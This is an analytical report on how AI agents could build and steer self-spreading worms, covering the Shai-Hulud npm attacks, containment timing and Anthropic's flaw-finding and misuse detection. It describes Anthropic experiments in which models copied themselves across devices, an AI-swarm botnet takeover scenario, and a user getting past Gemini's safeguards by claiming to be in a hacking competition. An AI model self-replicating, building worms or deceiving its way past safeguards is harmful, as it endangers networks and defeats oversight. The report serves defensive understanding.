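If the agent has no contact with the worm after release, it can learn about the spread only from news reports and security companies' advisories, which usually takes hours. It also can't change the released copies. Slammer and Witty were worms of this kind. Defenders who capture one copy can work out what every copy will do, but the copies send nothing back, so investigators have no channel to trace to the attacker.

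An update channel lets the attacker adapt much faster, since infected machines can check for commands every few seconds or minutes, as they did in the Hugging Face and NotPetya attacks. A simple program could count the infected machines almost immediately, but working out why some attacks failed takes reasoning and would probably take hours. The agent could then send new code to every machine it still controlled. A second wave would start from thousands of machines instead of one, so it would skip the slow early spread during which defenders might notice it.

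The command channel does not reach machines that the first wave missed, or machines that their owners have since disconnected or cleaned. Every copy must also contain a way to find its instructions, so anyone who analyses a copy learns where it looks. Defenders can then watch for that traffic to find infected machines, block it, or try to get the service behind it shut down. NotPetya's planners gave up their access through M.E.Doc when they used it to release the worm.

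An agent that releases several separate worms can learn from each one before releasing the next. It can study whatever the last worm sent back and security companies' reports on how they caught it. It can then change anything in the next worm, including the flaw it exploits. Defenders also use the time between releases, and they may recognise reused code.

| Arrangement | How soon the agent can learn | What it can change | What defenders gain |
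|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Hours, from public reports | Nothing in the released copies | One captured copy reveals all the worm's behaviour |
| Update channel | Minutes for counts, probably hours for causes | Code on machines it still holds | A channel to watch, block or shut down |
| Series of releases | Hours to months | Everything, in the next worm | Time to patch and to study the last version |

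### Three meanings of persistence

An attacker who can't adapt during the first wave may still be hard to get rid of. "Persistence" can mean staying on a given machine, keeping a population of infected machines, or being able to strike again.

Staying on a machine means surviving a restart or the removal of whatever brought the code there. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that the May 2026 version of that worm planted itself in the settings of Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and of the code editor VS Code, so uninstalling the infected software did not remove it. An attacker can write this into a worm before release, and it needs no reasoning afterwards. How much it helps depends on the machine. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* relays figures from the security company Wiz on the November 2025 wave, in which 87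 per cent of infected machines ran Linux and most of the automated build systems were GitHub Actions. GitHub normally discards the build machines it hosts after each job, so code planted on one would soon disappear.

Keeping a population means that the number of infected machines stays high although individual machines come and go. The epidemic equation can describe this with one more term. If owners clean a share r of the infected machines each day, and the cleaned machines remain vulnerable, then

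di/dt = K i (1 − i) − r i

and the infected share settles at 1 − r/K. With K at 0.4 per day and owners cleaning 10 per cent of machines a day, three quarters of the pool stays infected. The worm survives as long as K is larger than r, so even a very slow worm can last if owners are slower still. Patching works better than cleaning because a patched machine leaves the pool for good.

Criminals already use conventional software to control large botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that take commands from an attacker. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (DoNews, 2026) reports that the US, Germany and Canada acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators sold other criminals access to these devices. The Kimwolf botnet controlled more than two million devices at its peak, according to ETV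 Bharat.

The ability to strike again depends on the attacker, who may lose every infected machine and still return with a new flaw or a stock of stolen logins. An agent would probably help most with preparing new strikes, since preparation takes up much of the time between them. A scripted worm combined with an agent can therefore be both fast and persistent, although a new strike comes hours or days after the first wave. An agent isn't needed if the target machines stay unpatched.

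### How Shai-Hulud spread

The Shai-Hulud worms spread through npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. When a developer or a build server installed an infected package, the first worm searched the machine for logins and access keys, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). If it found one that allowed publishing to npm, it published infected versions of that developer's other packages. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that this needed no further action from the attacker.

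Unlike Slammer or the combined design, these worms spread through stolen credentials rather than a software flaw. They spread over hours because an infected machine can't reach the next one directly, so the worm has to wait until a person or automated process installs an infected package.

Some published figures make the worm's spread look faster than it was because they include packages that attackers published in bulk from a single compromised source. Unit 42's later account of the 2026 waves reports that on 11 May attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages within six minutes, all in one project, TanStack, whose release process they had hijacked. The worm then spread to more packages, bringing the total to 169 npm packages by the end of the day, which is only two doublings. On 19 May, attackers released 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, all from one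 developer's account.

Package counts are also a poor guide to the number of infected machines. According to Wiz, two packages accounted for more than 60 per cent of all infections in November 2025. Removing those two early would have prevented most of the damage, even with hundreds of others still available.

### What changed between the waves

Ampcus Cyber's *500+ npm Packages Poisoned in Shai-Hulud Worm Attack* dates the first infected packages to 14 September 2025, with further bursts until 16 September. In November the attackers made the code run earlier in the installation, which exposed many more machines. The new version tried to destroy the user's files if it could not steal anything, and it let the attackers send commands to infected machines. Breached.Company, a security news site, reports that the November wave affected more than 800 packages in 72 hours and 25,000 code repositories.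 Unit 42 gives the same repository figure, but the package count has weaker support.

In April 2026 the worm returned in an infected version of a tool for the password manager Bitwarden, which was available for about an hour and a half. Three weeks later, the attackers got into the TanStack project through weaknesses in its automated build process, the first time they did not need a stolen login to start. According to Akamai, the code that spread the worm from package to package stayed the same.

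The worm's source code appeared on public websites on the evening of 12 May, and from then on other people could release it. When infected Red Hat packages appeared on 1 June, Unit 42 could no longer say with confidence who was responsible.

A variant called ChainDrop appeared in August. On 5 August, Muncaster (2026) reported more than 400 affected packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher count from the security company Aikido. The two billion monthly installs are the normal traffic of the affected packages, not the number of machines that ran the worm.

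| Wave | Size | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 500 packages | First version |
| November 2025 | Over 800 packages | Ran earlier in installation, destroyed files, accepted remote commands |
| 22 April 2026 | One Bitwarden tool | Control address that the attacker could replace |
| 29 April 2026 | Four SAP packages | New targets, nearly the same code |
| 11 May 2026 | 169 packages in a day | Entry without a stolen login |
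| 19 May 2026 | 323 packages in about an hour | Stolen account again; searched password managers |
| 1 June 2026 | At least 32 Red Hat packages | Reused public code, perhaps by different people |
| August 2026 | Over 400 or over 1,300 packages | ChainDrop variant |
| September 2026 | Four packages | None |
| 8 October 2026 | One Tensorlake package | Control address that the operators could change through a blockchain |

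Unit 42 attributes the four waves of April and May to a group called TeamPCP. They came seven, 12 and eight days apart, so people not known to have used an agent could change their method about once a week. An agent might shorten that interval, but the attackers did not control all of the delay. In the TanStack attack, the malicious code lay dormant for eight hours until one of the project's developers triggered a routine release.

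The September wave shows that an attacker can strike again without adapting. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that, 111 days after the 19 May wave, somebody published four packages containing exactly the same code. By then npm was scanning each new package for five to 15 minutes before release, but the scan let through a file that security companies had been able to recognise since May.

### Eleven minutes to find the Tensorlake release

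On 8 October 2026 researchers found a malicious version of the npm package for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that they found it about 11 minutes after it was published. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) confirms that the package contained a worm that could republish infected packages. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) also links the attack to ChainDrop.

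Tensorlake's package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or 1.2 a minute. At that rate, about 13 people or machines would have downloaded the malicious version in 11 minutes. The true number could be higher, because removal came some time after detection, or lower, because some downloads are of older versions. In either case, an agent with a four-hour working cycle would barely have begun to study the results. A company that refused any package version less than a day old, as Unit 42 recommends, would have avoided the malicious version.

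The operators could change the address of their control server through a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company runs. Blocking or seizing one server would not have ended their control over machines already infected. As a similar fallback, the April worm could look up a new address in public messages on GitHub. It accepted only messages with the attackers' digital signature, so defenders could not take over the channel by posting their own address. The message contained only a placeholder when Unit 42 examined it.

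An address the attacker can change keeps the update channel open for longer, but it doesn't speed up the reasoning about what to send. In the published accounts, the important changes to Shai-Hulud came in new releases, not in updates to a wave already under way. By then the attackers already had the logins from the infected machines, so they had less reason to update the code on them.

### Logins that outlast the worm

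Stolen logins can let an attacker keep access without relying on any infected machine. In November 2026 an attacker used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to plant a credential-stealing script in thousands of projects, according to the Russian article *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). The security company SafeDep separately counted 8,093 projects with malicious changes over about 40 hours. The attacker could also turn short-lived permissions into lasting access to victims' cloud accounts, which could remain after victims changed their passwords and keys.

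Accounts hit by an October attack called GhostAction were about 1,000 times more likely to appear in the November campaign. Aikido, which found the overlap, does not attribute both to one attacker, because the tools and servers were different. Somebody may have sold the stolen logins, or the same poorly secured accounts may have been easy to break into twice. The November campaign isn't part of the Shai-Hulud family, and the write-up describes no self-spreading script, but it suggests how a first wave could make later attacks easier for anyone who holds the stolen logins.

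TecnoAndroid's *Worm npm testmetest* reports that the security company JFrog found the npm worm testmetest in 42 projects belonging to 11 legitimate owners, with activity going back to July. An earlier investigation had found it only in accounts that the attackers ran themselves. JFrog identified ten variants of the worm's files, which were packaged differently but all unpacked to the same program.

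### How much AI helped to write them

Unit 42 assessed in 2025, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had used a language model to write a script in the first Shai-Hulud worm. It based this on the comments and emojis in the code. This is fairly weak evidence, because people also write comments and emojis, and anyone who copies AI-written examples will copy the style. Even if the assessment is right, it would not show that an agent planned the attack or chose when to release the worm.

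The 2026 worms contain apparent references to AI that could mislead an investigator. In the TanStack attack, the malicious changes appeared under the name "claude", but Unit 42 concluded that the attackers were impersonating Anthropic's GitHub app. Worms have also hidden in the settings of AI programming assistants, which makes those assistants a means of infection but is not evidence of who wrote the code.

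The number of worms isn't good evidence of AI help either, because after May 2026 an attacker could copy the published code without much skill or a capable model.

Security researchers have shown more directly that AI can help with self-spreading code. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, mentions a worm that researchers at the company Calif built with the help of AI models. It could take over a person's WeChat account and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. People ran this research project, and it is unclear how much of the work the models did.

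### Amodei's forecast of a persistent botnet

Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for the AI industry to slow down. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

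*Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, from Tom's Guide, quotes Amodei's reasoning, which starts from the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei thought a swarm with greater abilities and similar motives could have been catastrophic. He added that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Experiments that Anthropic published a month later support part of the argument. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers ran a fairly large model, slowly, on 15 cheap Android TV boxes working together. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests in which GLM-5.2 copied itself from machine to machine, and that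 stronger models also completed the cycle. Models small enough for household devices could do many of the separate tasks but could not reliably complete the whole cycle. Anthropic projected that these smaller models could do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

Others in the security industry think a swarm could do great harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would only have to break into a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, argued that thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. Shai-Hulud gives their view some support, because a single hijacked project or account exposed software that very many people used.

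The main objections concern scale and cost. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says the internet is made up of many different networks and technologies, so a single takeover is hard to picture. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says ordinary botnets cost little to run on hijacked devices, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. Companies that sell access to models can cut an attacker off. Open models avoid this, but somebody still has to supply the hardware. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that Amodei had not shown how it would work.

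Anthropic expects such a worm to take days to make each copy, which also counts against a rapid takeover by reasoning agents. Its researchers call their estimate of the spread rough because it rests on one kind of device and one past botnet. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that nobody had independently verified the work.

The combined design avoids part of Lee's objection because the attacker pays only for the planner. But the planner is a central point that defenders can try to cut off, whereas the swarm in Anthropic's experiments would be hard to stop because it has no central point.

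Faster scripted worms would not easily infect the whole internet either. If agents turned fifteen flaws a year into worms and each worm infected 100,000 machines, the total would be 1.5 million, out of billions of devices online. Kimwolf alone held more than that at its peak. A flaw in something as common as Windows or PHP could expose many more machines, but the rest would remain out of reach until the agent found another way in. The damage estimate of $200 billion is also high, at about 20 times the usual figure for NotPetya.

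A botnet of several million devices that lasts for months is much more plausible, since criminals have built such botnets without AI. It is less clear whether agents could keep control of one while people were trying to dismantle it. The Toronto worm faced no defenders, and Anthropic made its tests easier than a real network, so neither experiment shows whether they could. Amodei also described what a swarm could do without predicting that one would do it, so the absence of such a botnet by September 2027 would not by itself prove him wrong.

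## Containing the outbreak in its first minutes

Defenders have about two minutes to stop a worm that spreads like Slammer. With Slammer's growth rate and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the epidemic equation gives about 130 infected machines after one minute, 14,000 after two and 73,000 after three. Congested links slowed the real outbreak, which may have taken as long as ten minutes, but that is still too fast for any defence that depends on a person responding. Automatic blocking might work if it were quick enough and covered enough of the internet. Otherwise the defences have to be in place before the worm appears.

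### The time available

Blocking must take effect within about (ln N − 2.2) / K of a worm's release to hold it to a tenth of its pool. For Slammer that is 111 seconds. By 164 seconds the worm has 90 per cent of the pool, so a delay of less than a minute reduces the share of machines saved from nine in ten to one in ten. For Code Red, with K at 1.8 per hour, the limit is just under six hours, which is long enough to wake an administrator, explain the problem and change a firewall.

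*Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* uses a looser time limit, ln N / K, where N is the number of vulnerable machines and K is the worm's initial growth rate. This comes to about seven hours for Code Red and 138 seconds for Slammer, at which point the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines.

People responded quickly to Slammer by ordinary standards. Moore and colleagues report that many sites were filtering the worm's traffic within an hour. To contain it, they would have had to respond within ten minutes at most.

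Detecting the worm was probably easier than responding to it. After one minute, 130 copies sending 4,000 probes a second each would hit a monitored block of 65,536 unused addresses about eight times a second, always with the same unusual message. A computer could detect that within seconds. People needed the rest of the hour to work out what was happening and change the settings on their own networks.

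### The Internet Quarantine simulations

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied how quickly and how widely a worm would have to be blocked to contain it, regardless of the technology used. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine probing ten random addresses a second. Those settings give a K of about 3 per hour, so the simulated worm spread somewhat faster than the real one.

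Chance matters early in an outbreak, because a few lucky hits give a worm a head start. After four hours the simulated worm had infected 55 per cent of the pool on average, but in the worst 5 per cent of runs it had infected at least 80 per cent. The researchers therefore judged each defence by those worst runs, not the average, and called it completely effective if it kept infections to 1 per cent of the pool after 24 hours.

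The study compared two ways of blocking a worm. Address blocking drops all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering drops any message that matches a signature, a pattern found in the worm's own traffic. In the ideal case, where every uninfected machine takes part and receives the blocking information immediately, address blocking had to react within 20 minutes to contain the worm, and content filtering within two hours.

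The 20 minutes is 1/K, the average time an infected machine needs to find its first victim. If the system blocks each infected machine sooner than that, the average copy infects fewer than one other machine and the outbreak dies out. The system has to do this for every new infection, whereas a content filter can stop all other copies once one has been captured.

| Probes per second from each copy | Address blocking must react within | Content filtering must react within |
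|---|---|---|
| 10 (like Code Red) | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | About 12 seconds, taking 1/K | 2 minutes |

The 12-second figure is an estimate from the equation, and the others come from the simulations. The top row is for holding the worm to 1 per cent of its pool, and the 100-probe row is for 10 per cent. The researchers did not model Slammer, but its measured growth rate corresponds to about 970 probes a second in their simulation, so the bottom row is a fair guide to it.

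These results assume that everyone takes part, which no real system would achieve. The results were much worse when the researchers put the machines on a map of the internet's networks in July 2001. Even with three quarters of customer networks filtering their own traffic by content after a two-hour reaction time, the Code Red imitation infected over a quarter of the pool.

Filtering by large internet providers worked better because other people's traffic passes through them. The ten largest carried about 88 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines. If the top 20 filtered, the worm reached only a minority of those machines, and if the top 40 did, it reached less than 5 per cent.

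Filtering by the 100 largest networks could not keep infections below 18 per cent against a faster worm that sent 100 probes a second, even with a reaction time of under a second. Those networks covered nearly 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines, but the worm spread through the rest.

Leaky filtering would still slow a worm. If 1.1 per cent of Slammer's attempts had got through, K would have fallen to about 3.2 per hour, and the worm would have needed roughly four hours to reach 90 per cent of its pool. The true time would probably be shorter, because some unfiltered paths connect machines inside the same network, where a worm can spread quickly. But even an hour or two would give people time to do something useful.

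### What has changed since 2003

Automatic blocking is faster. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026) describes a system that detects an attack on one organisation and blocks it at others. In a simulated campaign, the software finished in two seconds. Realistic equipment delays brought the total to 15 seconds, and the largest part was the four to eight seconds that network devices take to apply and confirm a new rule.

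If such a system had noticed Slammer after one minute and blocked it everywhere 15 seconds later, the worm would have stopped at about 450 machines. Blocking infected machines by address with the same 15-second delay would have narrowly failed, because an average copy of Slammer needed only 12 seconds to find a victim.

The 15 seconds covers only the steps after data about the attack has reached the system, and only in organisations that have already agreed to let a machine change their networks without human approval. The *Internet Quarantine* simulations suggest that nearly every path would need such an agreement, and a simulated campaign gives little evidence of how many owners would sign one.

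Networks may refuse to block traffic partly because they will sometimes block the wrong traffic. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) found that networks blocking malicious traffic also lose legitimate traffic, and that accepting more of this loss brings diminishing returns. In its model, raising the accepted loss from 10 to 15 per cent cut malicious traffic by only a further 23 per cent. The model covers malware in general over longer periods, but a worm defence that must decide in seconds would have less evidence for each decision and would probably make more mistakes.

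Content filtering has become harder because most web traffic is now encrypted, so a provider in the middle of the network can't read it to look for a signature. The filter has to sit at the customer's end, where the traffic is decrypted, and in the simulations customer filtering was much weaker than filtering by providers. A provider can still block by address or by port, the number that identifies which of a machine's services a message is for.

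Defenders have made the most progress in installing patches. In 2003 Moore, Shannon and colleagues wrote that a central authority able to install updates across hundreds of thousands of organisations would require trust and coordination that did not exist. Phones, browsers and home computers now routinely update themselves. Servers often don't, because their owners want to test patches first. An automatic update service can also let a worm in, as happened with NotPetya.

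### Defences that need no reaction

The most dependable measures against a fast worm are those already working when it starts. They reduce the number of vulnerable machines or lower K without anyone having to detect the worm.

Segmentation limits how far a worm can spread from any one machine. Suppose a company with 49,000 computers, the number Maersk had to replace, divides its network into ten equal parts and allows no traffic between them. A worm in one part can infect at most 4,900 machines, however fast it is. Real companies need some traffic between parts, and every exception is a possible path. An administrator account that works in all ten parts is another, and NotPetya spread through Maersk using an administrator's credentials.

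A service that is closed by default accepts no connections until someone opens it, and then only from the places that need it. Slammer attacked a port that critical internet traffic seldom used, so few of its 75,000 victims probably needed to accept messages from unknown senders on it. Closing that port in advance would have removed a machine from the pool of targets whether or not its owner had installed the patch. Closing ports also works against an undisclosed flaw, which has no patch. It doesn't help services that must be open to everyone, such as public websites, which are likely to attract attackers for that reason.

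Rate limits slow each copy of the worm by restricting how many new machines it can contact per second. A normal computer contacts few, while a scanning worm contacts hundreds or thousands, so the limit hinders the worm far more than the user. Moore and colleagues report that such a limit could slow a worm by up to ten times if every machine had it, although growth would remain exponential. A tenfold slowdown would have given Slammer a doubling time of 85 seconds and increased the time it took to infect 90 per cent of vulnerable machines from under three minutes to about 27.

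The benefit shrinks quickly when some machines have no limit. If only half of them slow the worm tenfold, K drops to 55 per cent of its old value, and Slammer still doubles every 15 or 16 seconds. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) notes that limits built into computers themselves would need a majority of internet hosts to upgrade. It proposes that a provider's routers impose the limit instead, by counting failed connections. A worm that guesses addresses fails almost every time, whereas ordinary users mostly connect to machines that exist. A worm that uses stolen logins inside a company network would produce far fewer failures and might stay under the limit.

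### Patching half the pool

Patching before the worm's release also slows the outbreak, because under random scanning K shrinks in proportion to the pool of vulnerable machines. If owners patch half of a pool of 75,000, K halves and the doubling time rises from 8.5 seconds to 17.

| Time after release | Infected, nobody patched | Infected, half patched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 130 | 12 |
| 2 minutes | 14,000 | 130 |
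| 3 minutes | 73,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 minutes | 75,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 minutes | 75,000 | 32,000 |

The worm still infects the unpatched half eventually, reaching 90 per cent of it in a little over five minutes. An automatic defence that needed three minutes would be useless against the original outbreak, but it would stop the slower one with 96 per cent of the unpatched half uninfected. Patching and automatic blocking are therefore more effective together than separately.

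The calculation fails if the worm does not choose targets at random. A worm with an up-to-date list of vulnerable machines wastes no attempts on patched ones, so patching reduces the number of machines it can infect but does not slow it. The same is true of a worm with stolen credentials, which can also get into fully patched machines.

It also fails when the patched machines are in the wrong places. If a company patches its public servers but not its internal ones, it has fewer vulnerable machines overall, but the share on its internal network is unchanged. Even a large reduction leaves a short outbreak if the worm is as fast as Slammer. With 90 per cent of the pool patched, the worm reaches 90 per cent of the remaining 7,500 machines in about 22 minutes, which is long enough for automated systems to respond but not for most people.

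Patching during an outbreak is not a realistic substitute. Moore, Shannon and colleagues estimate that designing, testing and releasing a fix takes days. The peer-to-peer study covers patches that spread from machine to machine, and its results depend on the ratio between the patch's speed and the worm's. Against Slammer, such a patch would have had to double its reach every few seconds, and someone would have had to write it beforehand.

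### Why a single exploit helps defenders

If a worm in the combined design carries one exploit, a single patch, filter or closed port works against every copy. Defenders can use it without knowing where the worm came from, how many copies exist or what the agent behind it is doing now. No single fix works against a reasoning worm that picks a different weakness on each machine.

Slammer was close to ideal for port filtering, because ordinary equipment could block its port without disturbing much else. Moore and colleagues warn that if the flaw had been in web servers or in the system that translates internet names into addresses, blocking the port could have done more harm than the worm. The PHP flaws of October 2026 posed this problem. Closing a website's web port stops the attack but also takes the site offline, so its owner needs a filter that can tell an attack from an ordinary request.

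A signature fails if the worm changes form from copy to copy. In the extreme case, according to Moore, Shannon and colleagues, each infected machine would need its own signature, and content filtering would be no better than address blocking. A filter that recognises how the exploit uses the flaw, rather than what the rest of the program looks like, is harder to evade because every copy must still use the flaw. A patch is safer than either because it removes the flaw.

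An agent might also prepare more than one exploit. Blocking a worm with three exploits would take three patches on each machine, and owners often install some and not others. NotPetya, which spread using two exploits and stolen logins, shows the damage such a worm can do. But each extra exploit takes the agent more work to prepare.

### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Defenders can use the same AI abilities to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing to give software companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found over ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

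Outsiders can follow this work only for open-source software, where Anthropic publishes its counts. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that maintainers have fixed | 97 | 629 |
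| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Fixes that users have installed | Not counted | Not counted |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, while the number without one tripled. Not all of the 4,458 need work. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check and says that they may include false positives. Maintainers will also decline to fix some of the real flaws.

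The empty bottom row matters most for a worm, because a fix reduces the number of vulnerable machines only when owners install it. Anthropic notes that a released fix may not have been widely installed, and these figures don't show how many machines the programme has made safer.

Critics count even fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 217, with only 15 added since early September. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every fix the company knows of. The larger figure is the better estimate. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco found and fixed in their own products.

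Human work limits how fast flaws can be checked and fixed. By November, outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidate flaws. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix.

Organizations fix software much faster when they alone are responsible for it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. A few months earlier, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 flaws found in two weeks with an older model. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes slower patching in open-source projects to their reliance on volunteers and to the slower procedure for reporting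 flaws to them.

Most of these fixes have little to do with worms. Exploiting a browser flaw generally requires a user to visit a page, and exploiting many of the published open-source flaws requires someone to open a damaged file. A few fixes are more relevant, such as one for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an outsider run code over the network without logging in. VulnCheck has found attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the findings matter little. The low number could also mean that owners fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

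### Disclosure and the race to install

People who find software flaws usually keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. The delay gives users time to update. Anthropic does the same, and its ledger shows only a coded fingerprint of each finding until the period ends, so the company can later prove what it had found without naming the software now.

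The 45 days before the finder publishes the details protect users less than they used to, because an agent that compares the patched code with the old could have a worm ready in perhaps two days. Users would then have about two days to install the patch.

Few users have ever been that quick. Moore and colleagues say that it took sixteen days for most machines exposed to Code Red to be patched, and that thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks. If owners patched at a steady rate and half the machines were safe after sixteen days, 92 per cent would still be vulnerable to a worm released two days after the patch, and Slammer's doubling time would rise only from 8.5 seconds to about 9.3. If half of the remaining machines were patched every day, only a quarter would still be vulnerable to the same worm, which would double every 34 seconds and take about ten minutes to spread. Installing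 patches faster therefore does more against a fast worm than a longer silence after their release.

Keeping a flaw secret is more useful before a patch exists, because attackers have no patched code to compare with the old version. The risk is that somebody else finds the flaw while the maintainer is working on it. VulnCheck argues that this is happening and cites the jump in ledger entries marked as duplicates, from two in September to about 1,650 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines those entries as the company's own findings reported twice, so they aren't evidence of rediscovery by others. The risk is still real, and Anthropic expects other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon.

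Too many vulnerability reports can lead maintainers to stop handling them privately. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick reports that since 26 October the project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because so many were arriving from all sources. Attackers can now read those reports as soon as the maintainers can. The danger is small if the severity ratings are right, since flaws that suit a worm should rate higher, but if a serious flaw were rated too low, attackers could learn of it before a fix existed.

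Finders could reduce the load by putting the flaws that suit a worm at the front of the queue. By the earlier rough estimate, there are only ten or twenty of these a year. Vendors could also give large hosting companies and network operators a filter for these flaws before publishing the patch, so that the filter is already running when attackers' agents begin to read the code. But each company that receives the filter is another place from which the flaw could leak.

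## Using the traces left before release and after the first wave

A fast worm gives defenders almost no time to respond during the first wave, but the agent that prepared it works for hours or days before release and may work again after the first wave. In both periods, the agent needs a language model and hardware to run it on. It may also need stolen accounts, information about targets or a channel to infected machines. Any of these can expose the attack, although defenders lose much of the evidence if the attacker runs the model privately.

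### What a model developer can see

When an agent uses a commercial model, every step of its reasoning passes through the developer's servers. The developer receives the patched code, draft exploits and error messages from failed tests, often before the attacker has connected to a real target.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used its Claude models to search for flaws in security products and network appliances. Their agents wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products in a private lab. One set of agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Outsiders could not have seen the lab tests, but Anthropic could see the requests to Claude behind them and banned the accounts.

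According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators find such cases through automated tools, enforcement staff, tips from other organisations and public sources. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts, about 70 a month, for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed.

The main difficulty is that security staff also compare patches with old code and write exploits to test their own systems, and attackers can pretend to be doing this. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that a China-linked user got help from Google's Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking competition.

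Suppose 10,000 people legitimately use a model to analyse a new patch and one person uses it to prepare a worm. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag about 100 innocent users and probably the attacker. Checking them all at half an hour each would take about 50 hours. Seven investigators could finish in a working day, which might be soon enough, but one would need more than a working week.

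### How long detection has taken

An agent might need only one to four days to prepare a worm, and the published cases of misuse often lasted longer than that.

Stolen access keys let an attacker use a commercial model through someone else's account, so the owner pays and the activity appears to be the owner's. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one such key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

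At the other extreme, Help Net Security reports that a set of leaked credentials was revoked about 24 hours after a botnet began using them. By then the botnet had made millions of requests, so the abuse was hard to miss. In the worst cases Mandiant investigated in 2026, fraudulent charges reached $1 million. By the earlier estimate, preparing an exploit would cost $10 to $2,500, which might not stand out on a large company's bill. So spending alarms are better at catching thieves who resell access than at catching someone preparing one worm.

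A developer also needs time after the first alert. When Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in 2025, it took ten days to work out the campaign's full extent. It banned accounts and notified victims as it went, which matters because an agent with one working account could finish a worm in that time. In another case that year, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, then built an automated screening tool to find similar activity and gave technical details to the authorities.

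Warnings to the public can take longer still. The FBI issued an alert on 13 November 2026 about ARTEX, an openly available framework for running attack agents, which attackers had been using since at least August.

The most encouraging case is Google's response to a criminal plan for mass exploitation, which it discovered before May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw and disrupt the plan. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login but required a valid password, so it would not have suited a worm. The same response would work against a flaw that a worm could use, because a patch protects a machine no matter which model wrote the exploit.

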